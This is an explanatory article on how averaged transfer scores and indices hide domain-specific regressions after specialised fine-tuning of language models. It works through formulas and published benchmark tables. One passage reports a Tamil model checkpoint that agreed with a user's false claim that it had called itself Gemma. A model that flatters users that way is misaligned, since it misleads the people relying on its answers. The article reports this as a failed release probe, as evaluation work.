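# How average transfer scores hide drops in particular domains after specialised fine-tuning

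## What is a transfer score, and what counts as a regression?

A large language model produces text one piece at a time. It computes from the text so far how probable each possible next piece is, then picks one. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers first set these by training the model on an enormous, mixed body of text, then adjust them with further training. This further training is called specialised fine-tuning when it uses data from one domain, such as mathematics or medicine, or serves one purpose, such as better use of software tools. Developers want the model to improve at the target without getting worse at anything else. Checking for losses is harder than checking for improvement because losses could occur in so many areas, and a common shortcut is to average the scores from many tests. That average can rise while the model gets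 much worse at coding, answering legal questions, following instructions or refusing harmful requests.

### Two ways of training a model further

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects questions with good answers and trains the model to imitate the answers. The examples come from human experts or, very often, from another model. Training increases the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the whole example answer (*Native Reasoning Models*, 2026, gives the full formula). The model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the question and the tokens before it, so this logarithm is a sum over tokens, and training moves the model towards the example one token at a time.

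In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the answers that score well more likely. The score, or reward, can come from a program that runs a unit test or compares the answer with a known solution. It can also come from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on RL training, treats designing these two kinds of reward as separate skills, because programs and learned models fail in different ways. Work with program-based rewards often focuses on mathematics and coding, where, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out, a computer can check answers deterministically.

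In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SFT with RL by training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. For SFT, they had a larger model write worked solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, and trained on the full text. For RL, they supplied only the right answers and rewarded the model for reaching them.

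Developers now chain many such steps. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained a public model in one stage of SFT and then seven of RL: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool-using agent work, and finally human preferences. The team put the stages with the most reliable rewards first, but the paper notes that this order does not protect earlier gains, because every later stage changes the same parameters. Stages four to eight could therefore undo coding gains made in stage three.

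### Benchmarks, domains and the reference model

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage answered correctly. A domain is a group of questions of one kind, and researchers define domains differently. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 16 benchmarks into mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which includes medicine, law and finance. Huan and colleagues sorted 12 into mathematics, other reasoning and non-reasoning tasks, which puts coding and medical questions in the same group.

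A test is in-domain if the fine-tuning data covered its domain, and out-of-domain if not. One of the models Hu and colleagues examined, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, was trained only on mathematics, so four mathematics benchmarks were in-domain for it and all the legal, medical and coding benchmarks were out-of-domain. For a model trained only on code, the coding benchmarks would be in-domain and the mathematics benchmarks out-of-domain.

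Every statement about improvement or decline also needs a reference model, the model before the fine-tuning or update, and the choice of reference can turn a decline into a gain. After its reasoning stage, Rufus-Air scored 88.0 on the problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The checkpoint (saved copy of the model) from which that stage started had scored 90.8, so the score fell by 2.8 points. The public GLM-4.5-Air, a sister model that its own developer had fine-tuned from the same base, scored 84.2, and compared with that model, Rufus-Air gained 3.8 points. Chang and colleagues measure each stage against the checkpoint it started from, which is the right comparison for finding out what a stage did. The one exception is the SFT stage, which began from a raw text predictor.

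Models trained only to predict text make poor reference models. They often fail a test because they do not answer in the expected form, so almost any further training looks like progress. A reference score close to zero can also barely fall, so a regression would not show. When selecting existing models for their comparison, Hu and colleagues required a starting model that could already give coherent responses and follow basic instructions.

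### From a change in score to a transfer score

A transfer score is a number for how much training on one domain changed performance on others. The simplest version subtracts the reference model's score from the new model's score on each out-of-domain benchmark and averages the differences. More elaborate versions compare that change with the gain on the target. The Transferability Index of Huan and colleagues is one of these. For each benchmark they compute the relative gain, which is the new score minus the old, divided by the old. They average the relative gains within each group of benchmarks, giving ΔR for that group, and then take

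$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{group}} = \frac{\Delta R_{\text{group}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}} \times 100 .$$

When the mathematics score has risen, an index of 50 means that the group's proportional gain was half that of mathematics. Any value above zero counts as positive transfer.

A regression is a fall in performance relative to the reference model, whatever the cause. Training may have damaged the ability, as the term catastrophic forgetting suggests, or the model may still have the ability but fail to show it under the test's prompt and format. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding model that responds to a question about an American president and then continues into computer code, which makes the answer hard to extract. For someone using the model, this is still a regression.

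The following figures are invented. They show a model before and after fine-tuning on mathematics, with 100 test questions in each of five domains.

| Domain | Reference model | After fine-tuning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (in-domain) | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| Coding | 55 | 63 | +8 |
| Science | 60 | 65 | +5 |
| Instruction following | 78 | 80 | +2 |
| Law | 72 | 57 | −15 |
| Average | 63 | 67 | +4 |

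The average rises by 4 points even though the law score falls by 15. The model now gets 43 law questions in 100 wrong, up from 28, an increase of about half. Leaving out the in-domain row still hides this drop. The four remaining changes add up to zero, so a simple transfer score would be zero, suggesting that the training did no harm outside mathematics. Treating those four domains as a single group and applying the Transferability Index formula gives about +3, which counts as positive transfer.

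### Three levels at which to read a result

Such a test gives results for the whole suite, each domain and each question. The +4 in the table is a suite-level result, an aggregate score that combines all five domains, so it does not show the fall in law.

An average for a single domain can still hide a drop if the domain includes different kinds of task. When Huan and colleagues trained their model by SFT on long worked solutions, its average on the "other reasoning" group rose from 30.2 to 45.3, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark in that group, fell from 29.7 to 21.9. Separate averages for all three of their groups would therefore not have shown that the model had got worse at writing code.

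Even a single benchmark score hides losses, because it is an average over questions. In the invented table, instruction following rose from 78 to 80. The model may have learned to handle two more questions and lost none, or it may have gained fourteen and lost twelve, in which case twelve requests that used to work now fail. Harmon and colleagues count these losses (which other researchers call negative flips) one by one, reasoning that remembering one fact does not make up for forgetting another.

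Even the result on a single question can hide a regression. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. A model whose success rate on a question drops from 90% to 60% has regressed, yet one attempt before fine-tuning and one after will both be correct more than half the time. Hu and colleagues ran their two smallest benchmarks 16 times per model to get steadier figures, but ran the other fourteen only once.

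### The matrix of results

Researchers in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another, had a systematic way of recording this before large language models became common. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) objected that most work in their field reported only the average performance across tasks. They proposed testing the model on every task each time it finishes learning one. With T tasks, the results fill a T × T table R, in which the entry R<sub>i,j</sub> is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. Each column shows how accuracy on one task changed during training. The bottom row holds the final scores, and the diagonal holds the score on each task just after the model learned it.

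From this table they derive backward transfer, the effect of later training on earlier tasks:

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

Backward transfer is calculated for every task except the last by subtracting the score just after training on that task from its final score, then averaging the differences. A negative value means that later training lowered scores on earlier tasks on average, and researchers call a large negative value forgetting. They recommended choosing the model with higher backward transfer when two models have similar average accuracy. The formula is still in use. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on image classifiers that learn from a stream of data, calls it a standard metric wherever the old tasks can be retested after training.

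The formula is a clear advance on final accuracy alone, but it is itself an average, so gains on some earlier tasks cancel losses on others. The full matrices in the 2017 paper's appendix include an example. In one experiment, the model learned 20 image-recognition tasks in sequence, using the method that the paper introduced to prevent forgetting. Backward transfer was +0.0042, in effect zero, yet 13 of the 19 earlier tasks ended below the score they had reached just after training, the worst of them by 6.4 percentage points. Gains of 17.6 points on each of two early tasks offset these losses. Several of the 13 losses are only a point or two and could be chance, but a reader who sees only the average can't tell that there were any losses to check.

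Later variants have part of the same problem. In *Is One Score Enough?*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against single aggregate scores for systems that keep notes in an external memory while their parameters stay fixed. They add a separate measure of forgetting, which compares the best earlier result on each task with the present one. None of its terms can be negative, so gains no longer cancel losses. But it still averages over tasks, so it stays small when performance drops severely on one task and holds steady on many others.

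For a model that goes through a single fine-tuning step, the record has only two rows, before and after. For a long pipeline, the full matrix takes many evaluations, and developers tend to fill in only part of it. Chang and colleagues publish such a table for Rufus-Air, with one row per checkpoint, and each row mainly reports the benchmarks that its stage targeted. For 14 benchmarks, the table gives both the final score and the score just after the last stage that targeted them. The average change between the two is +1.0 point, mostly because of a 10-point gain on one test of multi-turn conversation, but five of the 14 scores fell. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair real software, the coding-agent stage raised the score from 65.6 to 67.8, but the finished model scored 65.6 again. Two stages separate those last two scores, and the table has no results that would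 show which stage lost the gain. The 2.2-point fall may also be noise.

### Who relies on these scores

Developers use transfer scores to choose a checkpoint from the dozens of copies of a model saved during training. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how a team trained its Japanese language model further to retrieve details from long texts, testing a copy after every 250 million tokens. The team looked for the copy with the best balance between its retrieval score and a score for general Japanese text generation, instead of taking the one that was best at retrieval. This guards against a broad decline in writing Japanese, but it doesn't protect an ability that neither test measures.

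Users rely on published comparisons to choose between models. Chang and colleagues report that Rufus-Air beats the official GLM-4.5-Air on every benchmark except creative writing, where its win rate is 53.0 against 60.3 for GLM-4.5-Air. Rufus-Air has the higher score in any average over the table, but a user who wants help with fiction would do better to ignore that average.

Transfer scores carry the most weight in release decisions, which are seldom as simple as applying a threshold. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil language model whose developers fixed their release rule before the pilot runs. A checkpoint had to stay within one point of an earlier version on translation in both directions, match or beat its score on using tools, and pass every probe about the model's identity and about users in crisis. No checkpoint qualified. A run of late checkpoints failed only one item,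 by agreeing with a user who falsely claimed that the model had earlier identified itself as Gemma, a Google model. The developers waived that item and picked a finalist, which scored higher than the earlier version on translation and tools. They then read its answers by hand and found that it had fixed some of the old failures and introduced new ones.

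## How does averaging hide a drop?

Evaluating a model means choosing which questions to ask, how to score each answer, and how to combine the scores. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) writes these choices as three functions, with ordinary accuracy as the simplest case. If developers ask no questions from a domain, no method of combining scores will reveal a loss there. If they do test the domain, the combined score can still hide a loss because gains elsewhere cancel it, because a huge percentage gain from a tiny starting score outweighs it, or because the domain has too few questions to affect the result much.

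### Four ways to combine the scores

Let $R_b$ be the reference model's score on benchmark $b$ and $R'_b$ the new model's score, with $B$ benchmarks in total. The equal-weight mean treats every benchmark alike, whatever its size:

$$\Delta_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\left(R'_b - R_b\right)$$

The question-weighted mean pools all the questions, so a benchmark with $n_b$ questions counts in proportion to $n_b$:

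$$\Delta_{\text{question}} = \frac{\sum_b n_b\left(R'_b - R_b\right)}{\sum_b n_b}$$

The mean relative gain first divides each change by the score it started from:

$$\Delta R = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\frac{R'_b - R_b}{R_b}$$

A ratio index then divides the mean relative gain in one group of benchmarks by the mean relative gain on the training target. For the Transferability Index, that target is mathematics.

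The three formulas sum the same changes with different weights. A one-point change on benchmark $b$ has weight $1/B$ in the first, $n_b/\sum n_b$ in the second and $1/(B R_b)$ in the third. In all three, a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another. The same is true of the ratio index, because it is based on the mean relative gain.

### Gains elsewhere cancel the loss

Huan and colleagues' comparison of SFT and RL shows how much a single average can hide. It included one RL model and two SFT models, one trained on solutions with long reasoning ("thinking") and the other on solutions without it ("non-thinking"). The group averages below are calculated from the individual scores.

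| Benchmark | What it tests | Reference | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 9.3 | 37.0 | 13.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH500 | mathematics problems | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | olympiad mathematics | 27.9 | 25.0 | 22.7 | 33.8 |
| **Mathematics** | average | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
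| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | healthcare exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| **Other reasoning** | average | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
| CoQA | questions about a passage | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
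| IFEval | instruction following | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | recognising false content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| **Non-reasoning** | average | 45.7 | 21.1 | 29.0 | 53.2 |
| **All twelve** | average | 34.5 | 38.7 | 35.1 | 52.7 |

The thinking model's average over all twelve benchmarks is 4.2 points higher than the reference model's, but it scores lower on seven of them. Instruction following fell by 27 points. The non-thinking model also has a slightly higher average than the reference model and scores lower on the same seven benchmarks.

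Huan and colleagues report the three groups separately, which exposes the collapse in the non-reasoning group, but the averages within the other two groups still hide losses. In "other reasoning", the thinking model's scores change by +13.3, −7.8, +57.9 and −2.8 points. The 57.9-point gain is on ACPBench, and without it the mean gain falls from 15 points to 0.9. That gain would not help someone who wanted to use the model for programming, where it solves about a quarter fewer problems than the reference model.

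An average can also overstate how widely a model has improved within the domain it was trained for. The thinking model's mathematics average rose by 22 points, but its OlympiadBench score fell from 27.9 to 25.0. Huan and colleagues ran that benchmark only once per model, so the 2.9-point fall may be partly chance. However, the non-thinking model's score fell by 5.2 points, while the model trained by RL on the same problems gained 5.9.

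RL models can show the same pattern. Qwen2.5-14B-SimpleRL, a publicly available model in the comparison, gained 22.6 points on LiveCodeBench and 30.2 on ACPBench relative to its reference model, but its score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 49.2 to 39.1. Across the four "other reasoning" benchmarks, it had a mean gain of 11 points and a Transferability Index of +59.9, neither of which reflects its decline on science questions.

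### A tiny starting score swamps the loss

A relative gain is divided by the starting score, so a point counts for more on benchmarks where the reference model scored low. The division reflects the fact that going from 10 to 20 seems a larger achievement than going from 80 to 90. For the Qwen3-14B-Base models, one point on ACPBench counts 2.8 times as much as one point on LiveCodeBench, because the reference model scored 10.7 on the first and 29.7 on the second.

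An average of relative changes can hide a drop because a score can rise by any percentage but can't fall by more than 100%. If one benchmark score goes from 10 to 20 and another goes from 90 to 0, the average change is zero. The thinking model's score rose 541% on ACPBench but fell 26% on LiveCodeBench and 7% on HeadQA. The ACPBench gain outweighs both drops, and would outweigh five scores falling to zero.

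The choice between averaging scores and averaging relative gains can reverse the sign of a transfer score. If Huan and colleagues had put all eight out-of-domain benchmarks into one group, the thinking model's equal-weight mean score would have fallen by 4.7 points. Its mean relative gain would have been 35%, even though its scores fell on six of the eight benchmarks.

The low starting score on ACPBench may not reflect poor planning. Huan and colleagues used only its multiple-choice questions, and random guessing would normally get more than 10.7% of them right. The reference model, a raw text predictor, was probably failing to answer in the expected form. If so, much of the 58-point gain came from learning how to present an answer, and this improvement in presentation outweighs the losses in programming and medical knowledge when the scores are averaged.

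The same arithmetic causes trouble outside fine-tuning. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, studied "skills", which are written instructions that developers add to a model's prompt without changing its parameters. As one of their baselines, they gave the model Qwen3-8B ready-made skills that others had published:

| Benchmark | Without the skill | With the skill | Change in points | Relative change |
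|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 43.1 | 49.6 | +6.5 | +15% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 73.8 | 65.7 | −8.1 | −11% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 20.8 | 12.8 | −8.0 | −38% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 4.4 | 8.5 | +4.1 | +93% |
| Mean | 35.5 | 34.2 | −1.4 | +14.7% |

The paper reports the +14.7%, although the equal-weight mean fell. The whole difference comes from a four-point gain on spreadsheets, where the model had started at 4.4. Ni and colleagues publish the individual scores, which show two losses of eight points, but someone who reads only the last column would conclude that the skills had helped.

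### A ratio index can reward learning less

The Transferability Index adds another division, this time by the mathematics gain. This is reasonable because a model that has learned a lot of mathematics has had more opportunity to change elsewhere, so the division should make models comparable when some have learned more than others. For the thinking model, the relative gains on the four mathematics benchmarks are +300%, +298%, +41% and −10%, with a mean of +157%. The relative gains on the "other reasoning" benchmarks are +31%, −26%, +541% and −7%, with a mean of +135%. Dividing 135 by 157 and multiplying by 100 gives an index of about +86.

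For the non-thinking model, the mean for "other reasoning" is almost the same, at +134%, but the mean relative gain in mathematics is only +18%, about a ninth of the thinking model's. Dividing by this much smaller number gives an index of +741.5, more than eight times the thinking model's, although the non-thinking model gained no more in other reasoning.

The last column below leaves ACPBench out of the calculation.

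| Model | Mean relative gain, mathematics | Mean relative gain, other reasoning | Index | Index without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, thinking | +157% | +135% | +86 | −1 |
| SFT, non-thinking | +18% | +134% | +742 | −25 |
| RL | +176% | +148% | +84 | +15 |

The comparison between the first and third rows is perhaps more troubling, because neither an index of 86 nor one of 84 looks odd. The RL model improved on all four "other reasoning" benchmarks and the thinking model got worse at two of them, yet the thinking model's index is slightly higher. When one benchmark is left out, the RL model shows positive transfer, the thinking model shows almost none, and the non-thinking model shows a loss.

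These values are calculated from the benchmark scores in the 2025 preprint, and some differ from the preprint's own summary figures. The preprint reports +68.6 for the thinking model and +79.6 for the RL model. It also reports the RL model's "other reasoning" average as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0. Huan and colleagues have since revised the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the later version may have different values.

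A small mathematics gain, which is the index's denominator, also exaggerates losses. On the non-reasoning benchmarks, the mean relative loss was 45% for the non-thinking model and 65% for the thinking model. Their indices are about −250 and −41, so the model that lost less looks six times worse. If the mathematics gain were negative, a model that had become worse at everything would get a positive index.

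The formula gives an undefined relative gain when the starting score is zero, which happens with weak reference models. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, for example, scored 0.0 on both years of AIME. The published index for the RL model trained from it, +93.7, matches the formula only if the calculation skips both AIME tests. The mathematics gain in that index therefore comes from two benchmarks, while for most other models it comes from four.

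Huan and colleagues mainly check whether the index is above or below zero, which is safer than ranking models by its size. But even the sign is only as reliable as the mean relative gain in the numerator, and for the two SFT models a single benchmark determines that sign. The paper's conclusion that SFT on mathematics damages non-reasoning abilities doesn't depend on the index, because the individual scores show the damage directly.

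### Few questions, little weight

Pooling questions avoids the problem of small starting scores, but it weights each benchmark by its number of questions, which mostly reflects how easy the questions were to collect. Each year's AIME has 30 questions and MATH500 has 500, so in a pooled mathematics score MATH500 counts more than eight times as much as the two AIME tests combined.

In the invented example of a model fine-tuned on mathematics, the law score fell by 15 points while the average over five tests of 100 questions each rose by 4. With the same change in score on each test, the question-weighted average would rise by 8.2 points if the other four tests had 1,000 questions each, but fall by 8.2 points if only the law test had 1,000.

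Pooling questions is most likely to hide drops on expensive tests. A legal test that lawyers must mark by hand, or a set of conversations with users in crisis, will usually be much smaller than a multiple-choice exam that a program can mark. In a pool of 10,000 questions, a test of 100 makes up 1%. If its score fell by 50 points, the pooled score would fall by only half a point, and a gain of about half a point on the other questions would hide the drop. Giving each test equal weight protects small tests from this, but it also gives their noisier results as much influence as those of large tests.

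### The domain has no test

These formulas cover only the benchmarks that were run. *RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes an assistant used by technical-support staff at the Romanian agency that finances rural investments. The assistant searches past support tickets and internal documents for relevant passages, and a language model writes an answer from them. The search uses a retriever, a smaller model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can find passages similar to a query. Mușetoiu fine-tuned the retriever on 4,835 pairs of ticket descriptions and resolutions.

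On 300 ticket queries kept out of the training, the retriever placed the right ticket among its first ten results 66.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 85.0% of the time afterwards. Mușetoiu reports that nothing in this test, the training curves or casual use suggested a problem. He found that the retriever had become worse at finding documents only after he built a separate test of 126 queries about them. The right passage was among the first ten results for 84.9% of these queries, down from 88.1%, and in first place for 42.1%, down from 48.4%.

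These falls are small, a net loss of four queries in the first case and eight in the second, so chance may explain part of them. All five measures that Mușetoiu reports for documents fell, but they come from the same 126 queries, so they aren't independent confirmations. A local language model wrote the queries, which may differ from what staff would ask. The case is still instructive because the gap in testing is easy to understand. About 97% of the passages in the system came from tickets, and a developer who wanted to improve ticket search had good reason to test that.

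An average would have hidden the loss again, even with the new test set. The equal-weight mean of the two top-ten figures rises from 77% to 85%. Pooling the 426 queries makes the improvement look larger, about 12 points instead of 8, because more than two thirds of them come from tickets.

A label such as "general performance" can make it hard to notice which abilities an average leaves out. *Finetune Once* (2025), which presents a method for fine-tuning models for finance, medicine and law, measures general performance with four benchmarks. MMLU and MMLU-Pro consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K and MATH consist of mathematics problems. The paper combines the average change on these four with performance in the specialised domain, in a score that approaches zero if a gain in the domain comes with a large general loss. This works better than a plain average of the two, in which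 a gain in the domain could offset a general loss. But none of the four benchmarks requires the model to write a working program, keep to a requested format or refuse a harmful request, so a loss in any of these abilities would not change the score.

Developers can also test the right domains and still miss a drop if they break the results down only by domain. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports on models fine-tuned to write research plans. The version trained on machine-learning research scored higher than its reference model in all eight of the other fields listed, from economics to quantitative biology. The paper also breaks the results down by quality criterion, and the fine-tuned models do better on most criteria but worse on whether a plan is efficient in cost and effort. A table of scores by field would not show this drop, because each field's score combines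 all the criteria.

Even when every domain has at least one benchmark, the average depends on how many each domain has. Four of the twelve benchmarks in the comparison by Huan and colleagues test mathematics, the subject the models trained on. For the thinking model, these four gained 22 points on average and the other eight lost 4.7. If there had been only one mathematics benchmark, with the same 22-point gain, the overall average would have fallen by 1.7 points instead of rising by 4.2. Adding tests that resemble the training data will nearly always raise an aggregate score. Developers can do this without intending to mislead, since those working on a mathematics model will naturally collect mathematics tests.

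### Averages over models

Researchers often try a training method on several models and report the average effect. This can also hide a drop, because one model's gain can cancel another's loss on the same benchmark. After training on mathematics, the three models built from Qwen3-14B-Base changed by −7.8, −6.2 and +10.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The average change of −1.0 hides a considerable effect on each model. Someone using one of these models would see that model's change, not the average.

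Averaging over both models and benchmarks can hide even more. Ni and colleagues tested their method for writing skills on five models and four benchmarks, which gave 19 usable combinations. They report an average gain of 10.8 percentage points and an average relative improvement of 36.1%. The relative figure is so much larger partly because of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model with low starting scores, which accounts for 3 of the 19 combinations but about two fifths of the total relative gain. Scores fell in four combinations, with the largest drop for Qwen3-8B on AIME, from 20.8 to 17.5. The paper reports no statistically significant regression, so these drops may well be noise, but a user of Qwen3-8B could not tell from either average that there was a drop to check.

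### When an average is the right summary

An average is a good summary when a benchmark's questions are interchangeable. MATH500 is a sample of 500 problems from a larger collection, and the percentage a model solves is the best estimate of how often it will solve other problems from that collection, regardless of which ones it got right. But which ones it got right matters when the questions differ in a way that is important to the user. MATH500 includes both algebra and geometry, so a gain in algebra may raise the average but be of little use to a geometry teacher.

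An average over several domains is also appropriate when its weights match the way people will use the model. If $w_d$ is the share of real requests that fall in domain $d$, the expected change in the success rate is

$$\sum_d w_d\left(R'_d - R_d\right),$$

provided that the test questions in each domain resemble the real requests. In the invented example, the four domains other than law gained 8.75 points on average. If a firm divides its remaining work evenly among those four, the fine-tuned model is the better choice for it overall until law makes up about 37% of its requests. A law firm and a software company would therefore be right to draw opposite conclusions from the same table, and a published average with fixed weights can't serve both.

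A weighted average can justify accepting a loss, as it does for the Romanian retriever. By the top-ten figures, the fine-tuned version finds the right passage more often overall unless documents account for more than about 85% of queries. If the agency had needed to choose between the two versions, and most of its queries had been about tickets, it should have chosen the fine-tuned one. It would still have needed the separate figures to calculate this and to see that staff who mainly look up procedures would be worse off.

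Weighting domains by use also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A wrong answer about a legal deadline can do more harm than many clumsy summaries, and requests from people in crisis may be a tiny share of the total. Developers can give such domains extra weight, but they then have to decide how many better summaries would make up for one dangerous answer. The developers of the Tamil model Agaram avoided that question by making their crisis probes a separate condition for release.

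## How large are the drops when specialised models are tested domain by domain?

Training a model on one domain typically raises or lowers its average score on other domains by a few points, but its scores on single benchmarks can change by 20 or even 50 points. In the widest comparison, Hu and colleagues tested 18 RL-trained models, and the reference model for each, on 16 benchmarks.

### Eighteen models, sixteen benchmarks

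Hu and colleagues started from 466 reasoning models on Hugging Face and confirmed that 31 had been trained with RL. They kept 12 with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, public training data and a suitable reference model. They added Absolute Zero Reasoner-Coder-3B, a coding model trained on very little data, and five larger versions of models on the list, of up to 32 billion parameters.

The mean change, weighted by the number of questions, was +2.87 points in-domain and −3.19 points out-of-domain. Few models were close to both averages. The last column below gives each model's largest fall on a benchmark outside its training domain.

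| Model | Trained on | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Largest out-of-domain fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | mathematics | +5.4 | +1.7 | MedQA (medical exams), 26 to 24 |
| ZR1-1.5B | mathematics, code | +2.8 | −5.5 | FinBench (finance), 52 to 27 |
| Skywork-o1-8B | mathematics, code | +7.0 | −26.4 | TabFact (checking statements against tables), 64 to 7 |
| Fino1-8B | finance | −3.8 | −27.9 | LegalBench (law), 61 to 29 |
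| Absolute Zero-7B | code | +30.1 | −23.3 | LegalBench, 62 to 18 |
| Absolute Zero-14B | code | +25.0 | +24.3 | GSM8K (school mathematics), 25 to 8 |
| DeepCoder-14B | code | −1.9 | −5.7 | FinBench, 72 to 50 |
| OREAL-32B | mathematics | +0.6 | 0.0 | HumanEval (short programs), 65 to 10 |

OREAL-32B, the largest model in the study, has an out-of-domain change of −0.04 points, yet it lost 55 points on HumanEval and fell from 15 to zero on BigCodeBench, both programming tests. Its score on a third, MBPP, held steady at 72, so it could evidently still program. It had probably stopped giving answers in the format the other two tests require, which would still cause problems for software that relies on that format.

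The loss of 23.3 points for Absolute Zero-7B is misleading in a different way. The model improved on six of the nine out-of-domain benchmarks, including a rise from 11 to 80 on GSM8K and from 23 to 76 on TabFact. Giving each benchmark equal weight turns the loss into a gain of 14 points. The published figure is negative because of LegalBench, which must supply at least two fifths of the out-of-domain questions for the weighted mean to come out so low. (An appendix to the paper gives the loss as 38.8 points, which would require an even larger share.)

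The 14B version gained both in and out of domain, but its reference model had hardly been answering. The reference model got 4% of TabFact's questions right, while guessing between the two possible answers would get about half. Both larger Absolute Zero models started from such weak scores, and they have a large effect on the study's averages. Without the three Absolute Zero models, the mean in-domain gain shrinks from 2.87 points to 0.2, and the mean out-of-domain loss grows from 3.19 to 4.1.

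### The odds-ratio test

A difference in points doesn't show whether chance could explain it, so Hu and colleagues also used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares odds. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. If it improves to 70%, its odds rise to 2.33, and the odds ratio is 2.33 divided by 1.5, or about 1.56. A ratio below 1 would mean its accuracy had declined.

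The test is stratified, which means that it compares the two models within each benchmark before combining the results. For benchmark $t$, let $n_t$ be the number of questions times the number of runs, $A'_t$ the trained model's accuracy and $A_t$ the reference model's. The combined odds ratio is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t n_t A'_t(1-A_t)}{\sum_t n_t A_t(1-A'_t)} .$$

The test then checks whether the ratio differs from 1 by more than chance would explain. By this measure, ten of the 18 models got significantly worse out of domain, six got significantly better, and two showed no significant change.

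Stratifying prevents a mix of easy and hard benchmarks from distorting the comparison, but gains on one benchmark can still cancel losses on another because the test statistic, like the weighted mean, depends on the sum of the changes. OREAL-32B's gains and losses cancel in this way, giving it an out-of-domain odds ratio of 1.00. Averaging the ratios over models, like averaging relative gains, lets one very large value outweigh many declines. The mean out-of-domain odds ratio is 1.32 because Absolute Zero-14B has a ratio of 8.5, but most of the models declined and the median is about 0.9.

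Only five of the 18 models fit the familiar pattern of a significant gain in their own domain and a significant loss elsewhere. Another five got significantly worse both in their own domain and elsewhere, which suggests a problem beyond poor transfer, either in their training or in how they handled the test conditions. Four improved both in their own domain and elsewhere.

### Which domains helped or hurt which

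Existing models differ in their training data, algorithms and starting points, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They took one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and trained three copies by the same RL method, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The "knowledge" set covered many subjects but excluded mathematics, code and simple recall of facts. These are some of the results:

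| Benchmark | Reference | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programs using libraries) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |
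| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

Training on mathematics helped with most of the coding tests, but training on code didn't help with mathematics overall. Both copies got significantly worse on average in the knowledge domain. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in reasoning, since mathematics and code proceed in strict steps while legal or financial questions call for interpretation. That account fits the copy trained on knowledge less well, because it improved at mathematics and got worse in its own domain. Hu and colleagues attribute that decline to knowledge questions being too varied for practice on some to help with others.

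The "knowledge" average is negative mainly because of finance. Scores on finance and medical exams fell in all three copies, law scores barely moved, and scores on medical research questions rose in all three. The code-trained copy's average for its own domain also hides a loss, since HumanEval fell by 12 points while BigCodeBench rose by 14.

Some of these links look more favourable in the 18 existing models. Those trained on code gained an average of 15.4 points in mathematics, but that figure includes the two Absolute Zero models, which had very low reference scores. The paper also reports an average mathematics gain of 21.4 points for models trained on knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the two finance models, which did not improve in seven of eight mathematics comparisons.

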